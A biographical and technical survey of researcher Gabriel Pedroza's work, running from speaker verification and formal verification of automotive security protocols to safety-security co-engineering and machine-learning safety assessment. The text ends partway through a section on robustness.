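# Gabriel Pedroza: from the security of embedded systems to the safety of machine learning

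## Speaker recognition in Mexico and a doctorate on secure embedded systems (2007–2013)

Gabriel Pedroza, in full Juan Gabriel Pedroza Bernal, is a research engineer at Ansys, an engineering-software company that now belongs to Synopsys. They work on the safety and security of the computers inside cars and other machines, and on the safety of machine learning. Pedroza finished a master's degree at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana in Mexico City in 2007. By 2011 they were at the Sophia Antipolis laboratory of Télécom ParisTech, a French engineering school, where they received a doctorate in 2013. That date comes from the page *Juan Gabriel Pedroza Bernal* on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science. Judging by the affiliations on their papers, Pedroza worked from about 2014 at CEA-List, a digital-technology institute of the French atomic energy commission, and had moved to Ansys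 by 2024.

### Safety, security, models and proofs

An embedded system is a computer built into a larger device. Its electronics read sensors and drive mechanical parts (Encrenaz-Tiphene, 2013, *Formal methods for the verification of embedded systems*). A typical example is a car's brake controller, which reads the speed of each wheel and the position of the pedal and calculates how hard to brake.

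Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by faults, errors or insufficient performance. A broken wheel sensor that makes the controller release the brakes is a safety problem. Security is protection against harm that an attacker causes on purpose, for example by sending the controller a forged message that makes it release the brakes. The result for the car is the same, but engineers have traditionally handled the two with different methods and often in different teams.

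In model-based engineering, designers describe and analyse a system through diagrams before anyone builds it. For the brake controller, they might draw a box for each component, lines for the messages between components, and a chart of each component's possible states ("waiting", "braking", "fault"). SysML is a standard graphical language for such diagrams.

Formal verification means checking, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, that a model has a stated property, for example that the controller never stays in "waiting" while the driver presses the pedal. Simulation follows only some paths through a model, chosen by a person or at random by the computer, as Apvrille (2015) explains in a tutorial on the software that Pedroza used for the doctorate. It therefore misses any bug on the other paths. Formal verification covers every path in the model, but not behavior that the model leaves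 out.

### Telling speakers apart

Pedroza's first research applied machine learning to security. For their master's thesis, *Aplicación de las máquinas de soporte vectorial al reconocimiento de hablantes* (2007), they built a speaker verification system, which accepts or rejects a person's claimed identity based on their speech. The supervisors were Alfonso Prieto Guerrero and John Goddard Close. The thesis opens with *seguridad*, a Spanish word that covers both safety and security. Pedroza explains it as preserving a state considered normal or acceptable.

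Most earlier work had used other languages, so Pedroza recorded a collection of speech in Mexican Spanish. Seventeen people spoke into a medium-quality microphone in a university office with the door closed. They gave their names, read out digits and personal sentences, and all read the same passage about Plato at normal, fast and slow speeds. Pedroza had chosen the passage because its 318 speech sounds occur in roughly the proportions usual in Spanish. Fifteen speakers became the system's registered users, and the other two remained unregistered to serve as strangers.

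The program first filters the recording to keep frequencies between 300 and 3,300 hertz, about the range of a telephone line. To remove pauses, it measures the background noise at the start of the recording, sets a threshold somewhat above the average noise power, and discards every stretch below that threshold. It then cuts the remaining speech into overlapping windows of 30 milliseconds and reduces each window to a vector of 13 numbers that summarise its spectrum on a scale modelled on human hearing. About 32 seconds of speech yield 1,606 vectors per person.

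A support vector machine separates two groups of vectors, here those of one speaker and those of everybody else. In the simplest case it looks for the flat boundary, the set of points *x* with *w·x + b* = 0, that leaves the widest empty margin between the groups. The width of the margin is inversely proportional to the length of *w*, so the computer minimises ‖*w*‖² while keeping every training vector on its proper side. Voices overlap too much for a flat boundary, so the method maps the vectors into a space of more dimensions, where a flat boundary may work. The calculation needs only the products between mapped vectors, which a "kernel" function computes directly. Pedroza used the radial kernel, proportional to exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), which decreases as the distance between two vectors grows.

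Pedroza trained each registered speaker's model on 1,252 of that speaker's vectors and 2,800 from the other fourteen speakers. Pedroza then tested every model on 252 unused vectors from each speaker and scored it by the share of vectors it assigned to its own speaker. The test was repeated with two other methods. The first was a Gaussian mixture, which described each speaker's vectors as a weighted sum of ten bell curves and compared how probable a new vector was under that description and under one for the other speakers. The second was a small neural network with four hidden units, trained to output 1 for the speaker and 0 for everyone else.

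| Classifier | Valid speakers rejected | Impostors accepted | Lowest score of a speaker on their own model | Highest score of an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3.5–17.8% | 1.9–2.4% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian mixture | 4.2–20.4% | 4.8% | 62.7% | 60.7% |
| Neural network | 5.3–20.3% | 5.2–6.7% | 61.9% | 63.9% |

Fifteen genuine scores are too few for a smooth error curve, so Pedroza replaced each with 500 artificial values scattered around it. The table gives ranges because the rejection rate depends on how much scatter Pedroza assumed. The raw scores are a safer basis for comparison, and the support vector machine also does best on them. Its weakest genuine speaker scored more than nine points above the strongest impostor. The gap was two points with the Gaussian mixtures, and with the neural networks the strongest impostor scored higher than the weakest genuine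 speaker. The error rates are puzzling, though, because any threshold between 43% and 51% would have separated all the support vector machine's raw scores without error, and the assumed scatter (a standard deviation of about three points at most) looks too small to produce the errors in the table. Pedroza does not explain the discrepancy.

The main result in the thesis is a "performance" of 98.07% for the support vector machine, against 95.25% for the mixtures and 94.76% for the networks. The 98.07% figure deserves little weight because Pedroza assumed that only 15 of every 1,000 people who try the system are valid users, and under that assumption a system that rejected everybody would score 98.5%.

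A bigger doubt is whether the test data were independent of the training data. At first Pedroza kept the vectors in the order of speech, trained on the earlier part and tested on the rest, and the models did badly on phrases that had not been in the training data. Shuffling the vectors before dividing them raised the scores, but it also put neighbouring slices of a single spoken syllable into both training and test sets. A check with "real-time" voice used each person's spoken name, cut from the same recordings. All fifteen registered speakers matched their own model best, and the two strangers stayed below the 50% threshold for acceptance. One registered speaker, however, scored 65.5% on somebody else's model, and avoided a false match only because the system chose the highest score, which was 72.4% for the correct model. Each speaker was also recorded on only one date, so it is unknown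 how well the system would have recognised someone with a cold or after a bad night's sleep.

A more reliable result is that three of the fifteen speakers matched another person's model best when Pedroza did not delete the pauses. The pauses contained office noise, which sounds much the same whoever is in the room and blurred the differences between voices. Pedroza and the two supervisors presented the recordings, the pause remover and the comparison of classifiers in *A Speaker Verification System Using SVM over a Spanish Corpus* (2009).

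### The doctoral problem

In France, Pedroza's work moved from attacks through a microphone to attacks through a car's network. The project description for the doctorate, Pedroza Bernal's *Assisting the Design of Secured Applications for Embedded Systems*, starts with cars that exchange data with each other and with the roadside. Much of that exchange is meant to make driving safer, but it also exposes the car to viruses, leaks of private data, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding) and impersonation by other cars. A misused message can change how a car behaves and affect the cars around it. Ludovic Apvrille, who works on modelling tools for embedded systems, supervised the doctorate.

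Pedroza wanted formal verification and named state explosion as the obstacle. A component with 15 possible states is easy to check, but ten such components running side by side can be in 15¹⁰ combinations of states, more than 570 billion, not counting the messages in transit or the values of variables. A checker that visits each combination soon runs out of time or memory.

In his thesis, Pedroza set out to represent an embedded system's hardware and software, the security properties it should have, and "challengers" such as attackers and misusers, and then to verify the properties against those challengers. The method also had to be useful for safety and respect the limits of computers inside cars.

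### AVATAR

The fullest published answer is a 2011 conference paper, *AVATAR*, in which Pedroza, Apvrille and Daniel Knorreck extended an existing modelling environment of the same name. Knorreck, Apvrille and another colleague had already published the part that deals with safety. The extended environment was meant to let designers prove both safety and security properties from a single model, instead of building one for each and keeping the two consistent every time the design changed.

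The designer works in a free program called TTool, beginning by listing requirements in a SysML diagram and analysing how people will use the system. The designer then draws a block for each component and gives each block a state machine, which is a chart of its states and the steps between them. The next step is to state the properties to prove. Safety properties get a separate diagram because they tend to involve several components and their timing, while security properties fit on one line in a note beside the blocks. At the press of a button, TTool translates the model for an outside checker. Safety properties are checked by UPPAAL, which searches the states of a model with clocks, and security properties by ProVerif, which works out what an attacker could learn or forge.

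Pedroza's paper adds the security half. Previously, blocks could not share secrets in advance, users had to model encryption by hand, and the models had no attacker and no network to listen to. The extension added ready-made cryptographic functions, a line for declaring shared secrets, and a public channel that carries every message. The attacker follows a standard description published by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao in 1983. It can read everything on the network and build new messages from what it has read, but it cannot break encryption without the key.

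Suppose an engine controller has to send a fresh secret key *s* to a second controller in the same car, and both already hold a key *k* from the factory. The engine controller encrypts *s* with *k* and sends the result over the network. In the model, the designer writes one line declaring that the two blocks share *k* and another declaring that *s* must stay confidential. TTool turns each controller into a small program of sends and receives, and the confidentiality line into a query about whether the attacker can obtain *s*.

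ProVerif works with rules of deduction. The one that matters here is

attacker(encrypt(*m*, *k*)) and attacker(*k*) ⇒ attacker(*m*),

which means that whoever has a locked message and its key has the message. The attacker picks up encrypt(*s*, *k*) from the network, so the first condition holds. The second would require *k*, which never travels and which no other rule produces. No chain of deductions reaches *s*, and the secrecy property holds, however many times the two controllers repeat the exchange. If a careless designer added a step that sent *k* unencrypted, both conditions would hold and ProVerif could display the route to the secret. Because the search runs over deductions and not over every combination of states, it avoids much of the explosion that Pedroza had worried about.

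The case study was larger and came from EVITA, a European project on the security of car electronics. It concerned a protocol for giving a group of controllers a common session key. One controller creates the key and sends it, encrypted, to a "key master", which holds the individual keys of all the others. The key master checks the message, encrypts the session key again for each recipient and collects their acknowledgements. It then reports to the first controller whether all the recipients have the key. Every message carries a time stamp and an authentication code, a kind of checksum that only the holder of the right key can compute. The key master's state machine alone has about 15 states.

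Pedroza and colleagues proved that, under this protocol, an attacker cannot obtain the session key, read confidential data that the first controller later sends encrypted with that key, or forge the opening message to the key master. They also used TTool to show that the model could reach every state except the one in which the first controller accepts a message with an invalid authentication code. Reachability matters because a protocol that stalled at its first step would also keep its data secret.

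This is a good but partial result against the four aims of the thesis. The paper covers the system, the properties and the verification, but its attacker is an outsider on the network who starts without any of the keys, so the proofs do not cover a controller that someone has already taken over. The paper demonstrates only security. For safety it refers to the earlier publication, whose example was an elevator, so the EVITA case does not show the approach's main advantage, running both kinds of proof on the same model. Even so, the work lasted. TTool's website lists the 2011 paper as its reference for proving security properties. In 2014 Apvrille and Roudier introduced SysML-Sec in *Towards the Model-Driven Engineering of Secure yet Safe Embedded Systems*. It brings security experts into the design from the stage where engineers divide the work between hardware and software.

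### Updates over the air

Pedroza had already worked with Yves Roudier of the research school EURECOM. With Muhammad Sabir Idrees and Apvrille, they applied AVATAR to a harder setting in *A formal methodology applied to secure over-the-air automotive applications* (2011), which they presented in San Francisco that September. Car makers would have to update the software in their vehicles often, and would want to do so by radio. The paper's analysis assumes that the devices inside the car are trustworthy and that the danger lies in the wireless exchange. Its contribution is to address safety and security together at every stage of the method, from requirements to formal verification. The published summary doesn't name any specific property that was proved, so the EVITA protocol remains better evidence of what the method could establish.

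The question was well chosen. In *Secure Automotive On-Board Protocols*, Idrees, Schweppe and colleagues treated updating a car's firmware as a safety-critical operation and designed a security architecture for it. Researchers were still working on the question fourteen years after the San Francisco paper. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure* (2025) presents a ProVerif analysis of UniSUF, a 2021 vehicle update framework whose earlier security evaluations had included no formal proof.

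### What a proof about a model leaves open

A car can be vulnerable even if ProVerif has confirmed every property of its update protocol, because the proof covers only the diagrams, and the vehicle can differ from them in several ways.

Some of the gap comes from the translation. ProVerif lacks the arithmetic a controller uses, so where the model adds two numbers, TTool substitutes a new unknown value. The translation also drops timing. The EVITA messages carry time stamps so that nobody can record a valid message and replay it later, but Pedroza and colleagues list freshness, the property that rules out such replays, among those the method could not yet handle. They also give the translation rules without proving that the translated model always behaves like the original.

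The model also assumes that encryption is unbreakable and that attackers can't reach the wiring inside each controller. If a manufacturer picks a weak cipher or a thief reads the key from a chip, the car is vulnerable even though the theorem remains true.

The programmers who write the car's software may also depart from the diagrams, and a model that treats messages as abstract symbols cannot represent a memory error in the code that reads them. Generating the code automatically from the verified model would help, and the three authors named security-preserving code generation as one of their next topics. They also conceded that a model can become too detailed to verify formally, and that generating prototype code may then be "the only realistic option".

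## Designing for safety and security together at CEA-List (2014–2022)

CEA-List is part of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) and is based at Saclay, south of Paris. Its engineers write tools for checking software that must not fail. Two of these, Frama-C for source code and BINSEC for compiled programs, began as safety analysis tools. CEA-List has been adapting them to security under a 2022 partnership with the French defence procurement agency. Its Papyrus tool lets engineers draw SysML models, and Pedroza used it in several of the projects below.

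The slides for Suri, Pedroza and Leserf's *Model-based Approach for Co-optimization of Safety and Security Objectives* (2021) give Pedroza's affiliation as "Université Paris-Saclay, CEA, List". This does not imply a university post, because CEA is a separate public body that partners with the university.

Pedroza probably joined CEA between receiving the doctorate in 2013 and the end of March 2014, when a workshop opened in Cleveland where they and four colleagues had a paper. The paper's index record lists the institution as LISE, a CEA laboratory. This is weak evidence about any one author, because the record has a single institution for all five and the wrong first name for Pedroza ("Guillaume"). The record of a second paper, from December 2014, lists the same institution. dblp lists nothing between the thesis and the Cleveland paper, so a short post elsewhere is possible, though no publication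 suggests one.

### Attacks that trusted devices cannot see

In his doctoral work, Pedroza assumed an attacker who was outside the system and had no keys. That assumption poorly suits a smart grid, an electricity network that relies on connected computers, because many of its devices are in unsupervised places where an attacker can take one over. In the Cleveland paper, *Designing Sequence Diagram Models for Robustness to Attacks* (2014), Boutheina Bannour, Jose Pablo Escobedo, Christophe Gaston, Pascale Le Gall and Pedroza studied what the remaining trusted devices would detect.

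The designer draws the normal exchange as a sequence diagram, in which each device has a vertical line and each message is an arrow between two lines. A second diagram describes the attack. The computer then compares the traces, the sequences of events that the trusted devices would observe in each case. If an attack produces a trace that a normal exchange could also produce, the devices cannot diagnose the attack.

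The comparison uses symbolic execution. The computer runs the exchange with an unknown meter reading *r*, rather than a specific value such as 12 or 13, and records the conditions that *r* must meet on each path. One symbolic run covers every reading that would take the same path.

Suppose two flats share a supply cable, and their meters report *r* and *s* to the electricity company. A thief who controls the first meter reports a lower figure, *r′*. The company's server receives a plausible number either way, so the traces match and the attack goes unnoticed. A trusted sensor that measures the total *t* on the cable would let the server check that the two reports add up to it. Ignoring losses in the wire, *t* = *r* + *s*. The false report passes only if *r′* + *s* = *t*, which would require *r′* = *r*, so the check detects it. But a thief who controls both meters can lower one reading and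 raise the other by the same amount. The conditions *r′* + *s′* = *t* and *r′* < *r* have many solutions, which a symbolic search would report as a weakness.

The cable sensor in this example is a simple "security watchdog", a term that *Security Weaknesses Detection by Symbolic Analysis of Scenarios* (Bannour, Escobedo and colleagues, 2014) uses for a component that detects and signals suspicious activity. The same five researchers wrote this second paper, again using a smart grid as their case. They supplied predefined attack patterns that designers could apply to a scenario, so that the analysis could show which attacks the watchdogs missed. The patterns save designers work, but the analysis tests the watchdogs only against attacks that someone has already described.

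### Adding time, and testing the real system

A genuine message can do harm if it arrives late. For example, an attacker can delay an order to disconnect an overloaded line without forging or reading it. The security proofs from Pedroza's doctoral years did not account for timing, but *Timed-model-based Method for Security Analysis and Testing of Smart Grid Systems* (Pedroza, Le Gall and colleagues, 2016) includes it in the analysis.

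They started from an existing system and reconstructed a timed model of its normal behaviour through reverse engineering and symbolic execution. They then added attack scenarios to the model and executed these symbolically to check whether the system could detect the intruder. Finally, they turned the scenarios into test cases and ran them on the system. The example was part of a smart grid, which they analysed in a joint academic and industrial project.

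Symbolic execution can derive tests from a model. For example, a control centre might raise an alarm if a device takes more than 2 seconds to answer. The device needs *d* seconds, and an attacker who intercepts and alters the answer adds *e*. Symbolic execution splits this scenario into a path where *d* + *e* > 2 and the alarm should sound, and another where *d* + *e* ≤ 2 and the delay doesn't reveal the attack. For the first path, a tester might choose *d* = 1 and *e* = 1.5, delay a real answer by 1.5 seconds and check that the alarm sounds. The second path shows the designer that the system needs another defence against fast attackers.

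Testing the system itself narrows the gap between diagram and machine that had limited the doctoral proofs. A failed test is strong evidence of a weakness, but a passed test proves much less because it covers only one choice of values. Reconstructing the reference model from the system is also risky, since the model may include any existing mistake as normal behaviour.

### Why the two disciplines are hard to combine

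These analyses dealt with security alone. Co-engineering means handling safety and security in one design process, so that engineers find conflicts between them early. Pedroza discussed the obstacles to it in an invited paper in Barcelona in September 2018, published in the workshop proceedings *Security and Safety Interplay of Intelligent Software Systems*. Safety and security engineers work separately, use different concepts and methods, and have development cycles that do not line up. They also follow separate standards, such as ISO 26262 for the functional safety of road vehicles and ISO 27005 for information security risks. Pedroza also pointed to a lack of established metrics for assessing safety and security together.

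A car door is enough to produce the problem. Safety engineers want the doors to unlock after a crash, so that rescuers can reach the passengers. Security engineers want them to stay locked unless somebody presents a valid key. In symbols,

crash ⇒ unlocked, and no key ⇒ locked.

The two rules conflict only when a car crashes and nobody at the door has the key, so each team can verify its own rule without noticing a problem. Most designers would give the crash rule priority, but that gives thieves a reason to forge a crash signal.

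One remedy is to fit two crash sensors and unlock the doors only if both signal a crash. Suppose each sensor misses one crash in a hundred, independently of the other. The doors then stay locked in about 2% of crashes (1 − 0.99²). If a signal from either sensor is enough, they stay locked in only one crash in 10,000 (0.01²), but the thief needs to forge one signal instead of two.

The designer can quantify the safety side of that choice but not the risk from the thief. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues argue in *ERCIM News* that nobody can meaningfully measure the likelihood of an attack, partly because an attacker's motivation may change over time. They add that engineers treat safety as non-negotiable, whereas companies have traditionally treated security as a business decision about how much protection to buy.

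Encrypting the crash signal would make it harder to forge but add a delay. Suri and colleagues give a similar example for keyless entry, where stronger encryption makes the car take longer to decrypt and acknowledge a message. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, classify such conflicts by the stage of development or deployment at which they arise. They look to defence in depth for solutions, using several layers of protection so that no single layer has to be perfect. For the door, a designer might combine an encrypted crash signal with a rule that ignores the signal when the car is parked and empty.

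### Ranking attacks by the harm they could do

The harm an attack would cause is easier to estimate than its likelihood. In 2020 Pedroza and Guillaume Mockly published a method and supporting framework that, according to the paper's title on dblp, uses safety criteria to guide the analysis of security risks. On that principle, a forged signal that opens a car's doors at motorway speed would rank above one that opens them in a car park, even if the second is far more common and leads to the theft of a laptop.

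PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018, took a similar approach, with recommendations for managing security risks that might compromise the safety of connected cars (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024). The drawback of ranking attacks by their effect on safety is that those that injure nobody, such as the theft of personal data, rank lowest and need a separate analysis.

### Searching for the best compromise

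Engineers can use a ranking of threats to decide which to deal with first, but not to choose which parts to buy. Pedroza took up the problem of choosing parts in 2021 with Kunal Suri and Patrick Leserf. Leserf worked at the engineering school ESTACA, where Suri held a postdoctoral fellowship during the project.

Their case was a car safety system with image sensors, a processor and in-car networks. It has to be fail-safe, and an attacker might reach it through the network or the camera. The designer must choose the chips and decide how much redundancy to pay for. For example, the designer might use a single chip from Samsung or STMicro, or add a second chip of the same or a different make.

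The designer enters the requirements in SysML and labels each one as safety or security. Another diagram shows the available components, their cost and reliability, and the kinds of combination the designer will accept. Papyrus turns this diagram into a Python program that expresses the choice as a set of constraints, and a solver lists the combinations that satisfy them. The engineers then look at the Pareto front. A design is on the front if no other design improves on its cost or failure rate without being worse on the other measure.

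Suppose chip A costs 40 and fails with probability 0.2, chip B costs 60 and fails with probability 0.1, and the system works as long as one chip does. If the chips fail independently, two As cost 80 and fail together with probability 0.04. A single better chip that costs 90 and fails with probability 0.05 is left off the front because the two As are cheaper and more reliable. One A with one B costs 100 and fails with probability 0.02, so it stays on the front as a more expensive but more reliable option. Suri and colleagues then applied limits to the front, such as a cost of at most 150 and a failure rate of at most 0.05, or limits of 120 and 0.10.

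This works well for safety, but security enters the calculation only through the cost of hardware, which Suri and colleagues chose because safety and security both affect it. An encryption chip therefore makes a design look more expensive, while the attacks it prevents are not counted. The failure rate can also be misleading, because two identical chips may break down independently, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one has found it in both. A pair of different chips may therefore be safer than its failure rate suggests.

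The three researchers initially named "breakability" as a measurable objective, but their experiment compared only cost and failure rate. They describe the solutions as "(quasi) optimal" and leave two tasks for later work, which are to add more objectives, including some specific to security, and to try the method on larger systems. The lack of a security objective is the same metrics problem from Pedroza's 2018 paper.

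### One system at three levels

With Megha Quamara and Brahim Hamid, Pedroza worked on how to turn a broad requirement into detailed ones. Their 2021 paper, *Multi-layered model-based design approach towards system safety and security co-engineering*, describes a system at the level of its mission, then its functions, then the architecture that carries them out. They applied this approach to connected vehicles, where a mission-level rule might be that a car brakes only on orders from its own convoy. At the functional level, this could become a rule that the braking function ignores unchecked messages, and at the architectural level, that the brake controller verifies an authentication code.

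In December 2021, the three researchers called the work unfinished in a two-page paper, *Introducing a multi-layered model-based design approach towards safety-security co-engineering*. By September 2022 they had added libraries of predefined safety and security properties, which engineers can adapt to each level. *Facilitating safety and security co-design and formal analysis in multi-layered system modeling* (Quamara, Pedroza and Hamid, 2022) describes these libraries and the tools engineers use, Papyrus to draw the system and Rodin to verify it.

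Rodin works with a mathematical language called Event-B. A model in Event-B has variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are statements that must always be true. To prove an invariant, Rodin generates small theorems called proof obligations. One is that the invariant holds at the start. The others are that each event preserves it:

invariant before the event, and the event occurs ⇒ invariant after the event.

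If all of these are true, the invariant holds in every state the model can reach. Because the method doesn't require listing the states one by one, it avoids the state explosion that Pedroza faced during the doctorate.

The car door example shows why it helps to prove safety and security properties together. Engineers can model the two door rules as invariants and add an event in which a car crashes and its doors open with no key present. This event preserves the safety rule but breaks the security rule, so one proof obligation can't be proved and the engineers discover the conflict before anyone builds a lock. They still have to decide which rule takes priority. AVATAR, the environment from Pedroza's doctorate, could have missed the conflict because it sent safety and security properties to different checkers.

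Quamara, Pedroza and Hamid (2022) report 91 proof obligations in *Formal Analysis Approach for Multi-layered System Safety and Security Co-engineering*. Of these, 32 concerned the initial values of variables and 48 the system specification, which leaves 11 for the safety and security invariants. This is a reasonable demonstration on a small model, which is much simpler than the design of a whole car. Event-B has no built-in attacker like ProVerif's, so the proofs cover only the attacks that engineers write into the model.

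Detecting conflicts between safety and security requirements was still a research topic at CEA several years later. *AI enhanced MBSE framework for joint safety and security analysis*, CEA's description of a doctoral project due to start in October 2025, lists it among the open questions. The contact for applicants was Asma Smaoui, who had published with Pedroza in 2018.

### Privacy by design

Between 2020 and 2022 Pedroza applied the same model-based approach to personal data. dblp lists three papers: PDP-ReqLite, a lightweight method for working out privacy requirements, with Nicolás Díaz Ferreyra and others (2020); a model-based approach to data protection by design, with Mockly and two others (2021); and a general representation for modelling privacy, with Myriam Clouet and others (2022). Judging by their subjects, the first two were part of PDP4E, a European project for which CEA-List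 built a design tool. CEA-List's *Papyrus keeps an eye on digital systems* explains that the tool expresses legal obligations under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, as functional requirements and technical constraints. For example, a person's right to have data erased might become a delete function and a constraint that the system keep a record of every copy. Software can check that a design meets the constraint, but someone who knows the law has to judge whether it is the right constraint.

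## Machine-learning safety: design methods and workshops (2018–2024)

Pedroza's work on security and co-engineering started from models in which a designer specifies what each component should do. Engineers don't write such a model for a component that learns, but instead collect examples and run a training program that adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples well enough. Pedroza had trained voice models in Mexico in a similar way, and from 2018 worked on how to show that a system with learned components is safe enough to use.

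### Why existing standards fit learned components badly

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, suits software that people write. Engineers state a requirement, such as "brake if an obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead", then write and test the code for it. If a test fails, they can look for the faulty line. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no line of code for children or for people in wheelchairs. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use learning. If they retrain the network to correct one error, it may start to fail on images that it used to get right.

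Testing alone can't easily show that a machine-learning component fails rarely enough to be safe. A component that fails with probability *p* on each independent test will pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, testers need about three million passes in a row. The test images must also be typical of what the vehicle will meet, and testers must start the count again after retraining.

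Another difficulty is that engineers cannot list in advance all the conditions on a public street. A white paper from fortiss, a research institute in Munich, points out that ISO 26262 and two related standards implicitly assume a closed environment, where such a list is possible.

### A vehicle with no driver

The earliest paper on an autonomous vehicle in dblp's list of Pedroza's work is *Representative Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle for Public Transportation* (Adedjouma, Pedroza and Bannour, 2018). Pedroza wrote it with Morayo Adedjouma, a colleague at CEA-List, and Boutheina Bannour, who had worked with him on the smart-grid attacks. They presented it in Singapore at a symposium on real-time computing.

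For road vehicles, safety assessment usually begins with the hazard analysis and risk assessment that ISO 26262 prescribes. Engineers list what could go wrong in each driving situation, then grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily somebody could avert the harm. Together, the grades give a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to a vehicle that operates without human supervision to shield roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder.

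The third grade becomes a problem when a vehicle has no driver. If a fault steers a bus towards oncoming traffic, the possible injuries are fatal, and buses often meet oncoming traffic, so the first two grades are at their maximum. The hazard is then rated level C if a driver could normally correct the steering, but level D if nobody can take over.

Passengers on public transport also stand and often wear no seat belt, so a needless emergency stop can injure them. A designer can't make such a bus safe just by programming it to brake in every uncertain situation.

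### Safety from the start of the design

A year later Pedroza and Adedjouma proposed a general development process in *Safe-by-Design Development Method for Artificial Intelligent Based Systems* (2019). They considered existing engineering methods and standards barely applicable to AI. Engineers had no common criteria for judging how safe an AI system was, and some development phases depended on the technology chosen, so a procedure written for one kind of AI might not suit another. Their proposal combines a method with a reference AI architecture and a set of safety principles.

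A reference architecture is a general plan of the parts that systems of one type share. For a driverless bus, it might show sensors, a component that recognises objects, another that chooses a speed, and the brakes and motor. It lets engineers ask the same safety questions of systems that use very different AI techniques. They can also see where to apply a safety principle, such as never giving a learned component sole control of a dangerous action.

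Suppose a network on the bus chooses the speed. Following that principle, the designer adds a simple program that reads a laser rangefinder and brakes if anything is within stopping distance. At speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, that distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 8.75 metres. The program is short enough to develop under ISO 26262 and to verify with the kind of proof Pedroza had used before. But it would brake for a drifting plastic bag and react too late to a child who runs out 3 metres ahead.

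Yakymets, a CEA colleague, laid out a procedure with a similar aim in *Towards Safe-by-Design Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Engineers first set the objectives and requirements, and plan the safety work alongside them. They divide the system into functions and decide which of these need AI. For each AI component, they gather data, choose a technique and design an objective function, the score they train the model to improve. Meanwhile, they run a conventional hazard analysis and turn its results into safety requirements for the model. If the model does not meet them, the engineers diagnose the problem and repeat the process. If it does, they integrate it and test the whole system.

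A safety requirement can enter the objective function as a penalty. Suppose the hazard analysis leads engineers to treat a missed pedestrian as 100 times worse than a false alarm. If the network gives a probability *q* that someone is in the road, braking is the better choice whenever 100*q* > 1 − *q*, so whenever *q* is above about 1%. A bus following this rule would brake for many shadows, which could injure passengers standing in the aisle. The penalty makes this compromise explicit, but people still have to choose how large it should be.

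Pedroza and Adedjouma's abstract mentions no trial on a working system, and Yakymets left validation on industrial case studies for later. Yakymets also noted that the safety analysis relies on data that may not represent the endless variety of situations a system can face, a weakness that reordering the steps would not remove. The 2019 method is therefore best read as a proposal. Pedroza and Adedjouma's complaint about standards was sound, though. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given carmakers an AI safety lifecycle. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) explains that teams following this lifecycle refine their safety requirements as they learn from development.

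### Adding written knowledge to learned components

Pedroza's next papers on AI came out of work with French industry. He wrote *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms* (2022) with the first author, Juliette Mattioli of the electronics company Thales, and two other co-authors, who worked at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Renault.

The four start from a gap between AI that works in experiments and AI that an authority could certify. They attribute it both to problems that systems, safety and security engineering had not solved before AI arrived and to new ones that AI brings, such as autonomy and a reliance on heuristics. Heuristics usually work, but certifiers expect the same correct result every time.

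They distinguish data-driven AI, which learns from examples, from knowledge-based AI, which reasons with facts and rules written by people. In their view, researchers had concentrated on data-driven AI and neglected knowledge-based AI. They call for more work on knowledge engineering and see hybrid AI as the way to combine the two.

Combining a network with explicit rules can catch some of the network's errors. Suppose a car's network misreads a dirty speed-limit sign in a residential street as "80". If the car also has a rule that residential streets in that country have a limit of 50 or less, it rejects the reading and stays at 50. An engineer can inspect the rule, and an auditor can check it against the law. The rule fails if the map wrongly marks the street as residential. Rules also help least where learning is most useful, such as in recognising pedestrians, because nobody can write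 down the knowledge needed to correct the network.

The paper's poster groups the necessary work under five engineering disciplines. For example, data engineers have to check that the training data are representative, and safety engineers have to check that the system is robust and that its properties are provable. The agenda is useful, but the paper's contribution is conceptual. It offers a way of classifying approaches and an argument about which to develop, but does not establish that hybrid systems are easier to certify.

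### Scoring trustworthiness

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to calculate an overall result when engineers must check a couple of dozen qualities. Its eight authors, including Pedroza, wrote it for Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for "trust"), a research programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems. The French government funded the work under its France 2030 investment plan.

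They concede that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, since there is no reference quantity to compare it with, as there is for length. What engineers can do is place each attribute on a scale. The method has four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree, under technology, interaction with people, ethics, and outside checks such as certification.
2. Find a number for each attribute at the ends of the branches.
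3. Convert the numbers to a common scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (completely satisfactory).
4. Combine them into an overall score.

For the second step, the paper collects existing measures. The timeliness of data, for example, is (1 − age/shelf life)ˢ. Experts choose the shelf life and the exponent *s*, so the score can depend a good deal on their opinion. A six-month-old street map with a shelf life of a year scores 0.5 if *s* is 1, and 0.25 if *s* is 2. The authors found no agreed scale for explainability, and people have to judge the quality of the explanations.

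The paper's definition of precision is wrong in a way that matters for safety. According to the paper, a precision close to 1 means that a model has missed no true positives, but precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. A detector that finds 50 of 100 pedestrians and raises no false alarms has a precision of 1, even though it missed half the pedestrians. Those misses show up in its recall, which is 0.5 and which the paper defines correctly.

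The treatment of robustness is more careful. A model *M* is locally robust at an input *x* if every input *x′* within a small distance *δ* gets the same answer:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *δ* ⇒ *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x′*).

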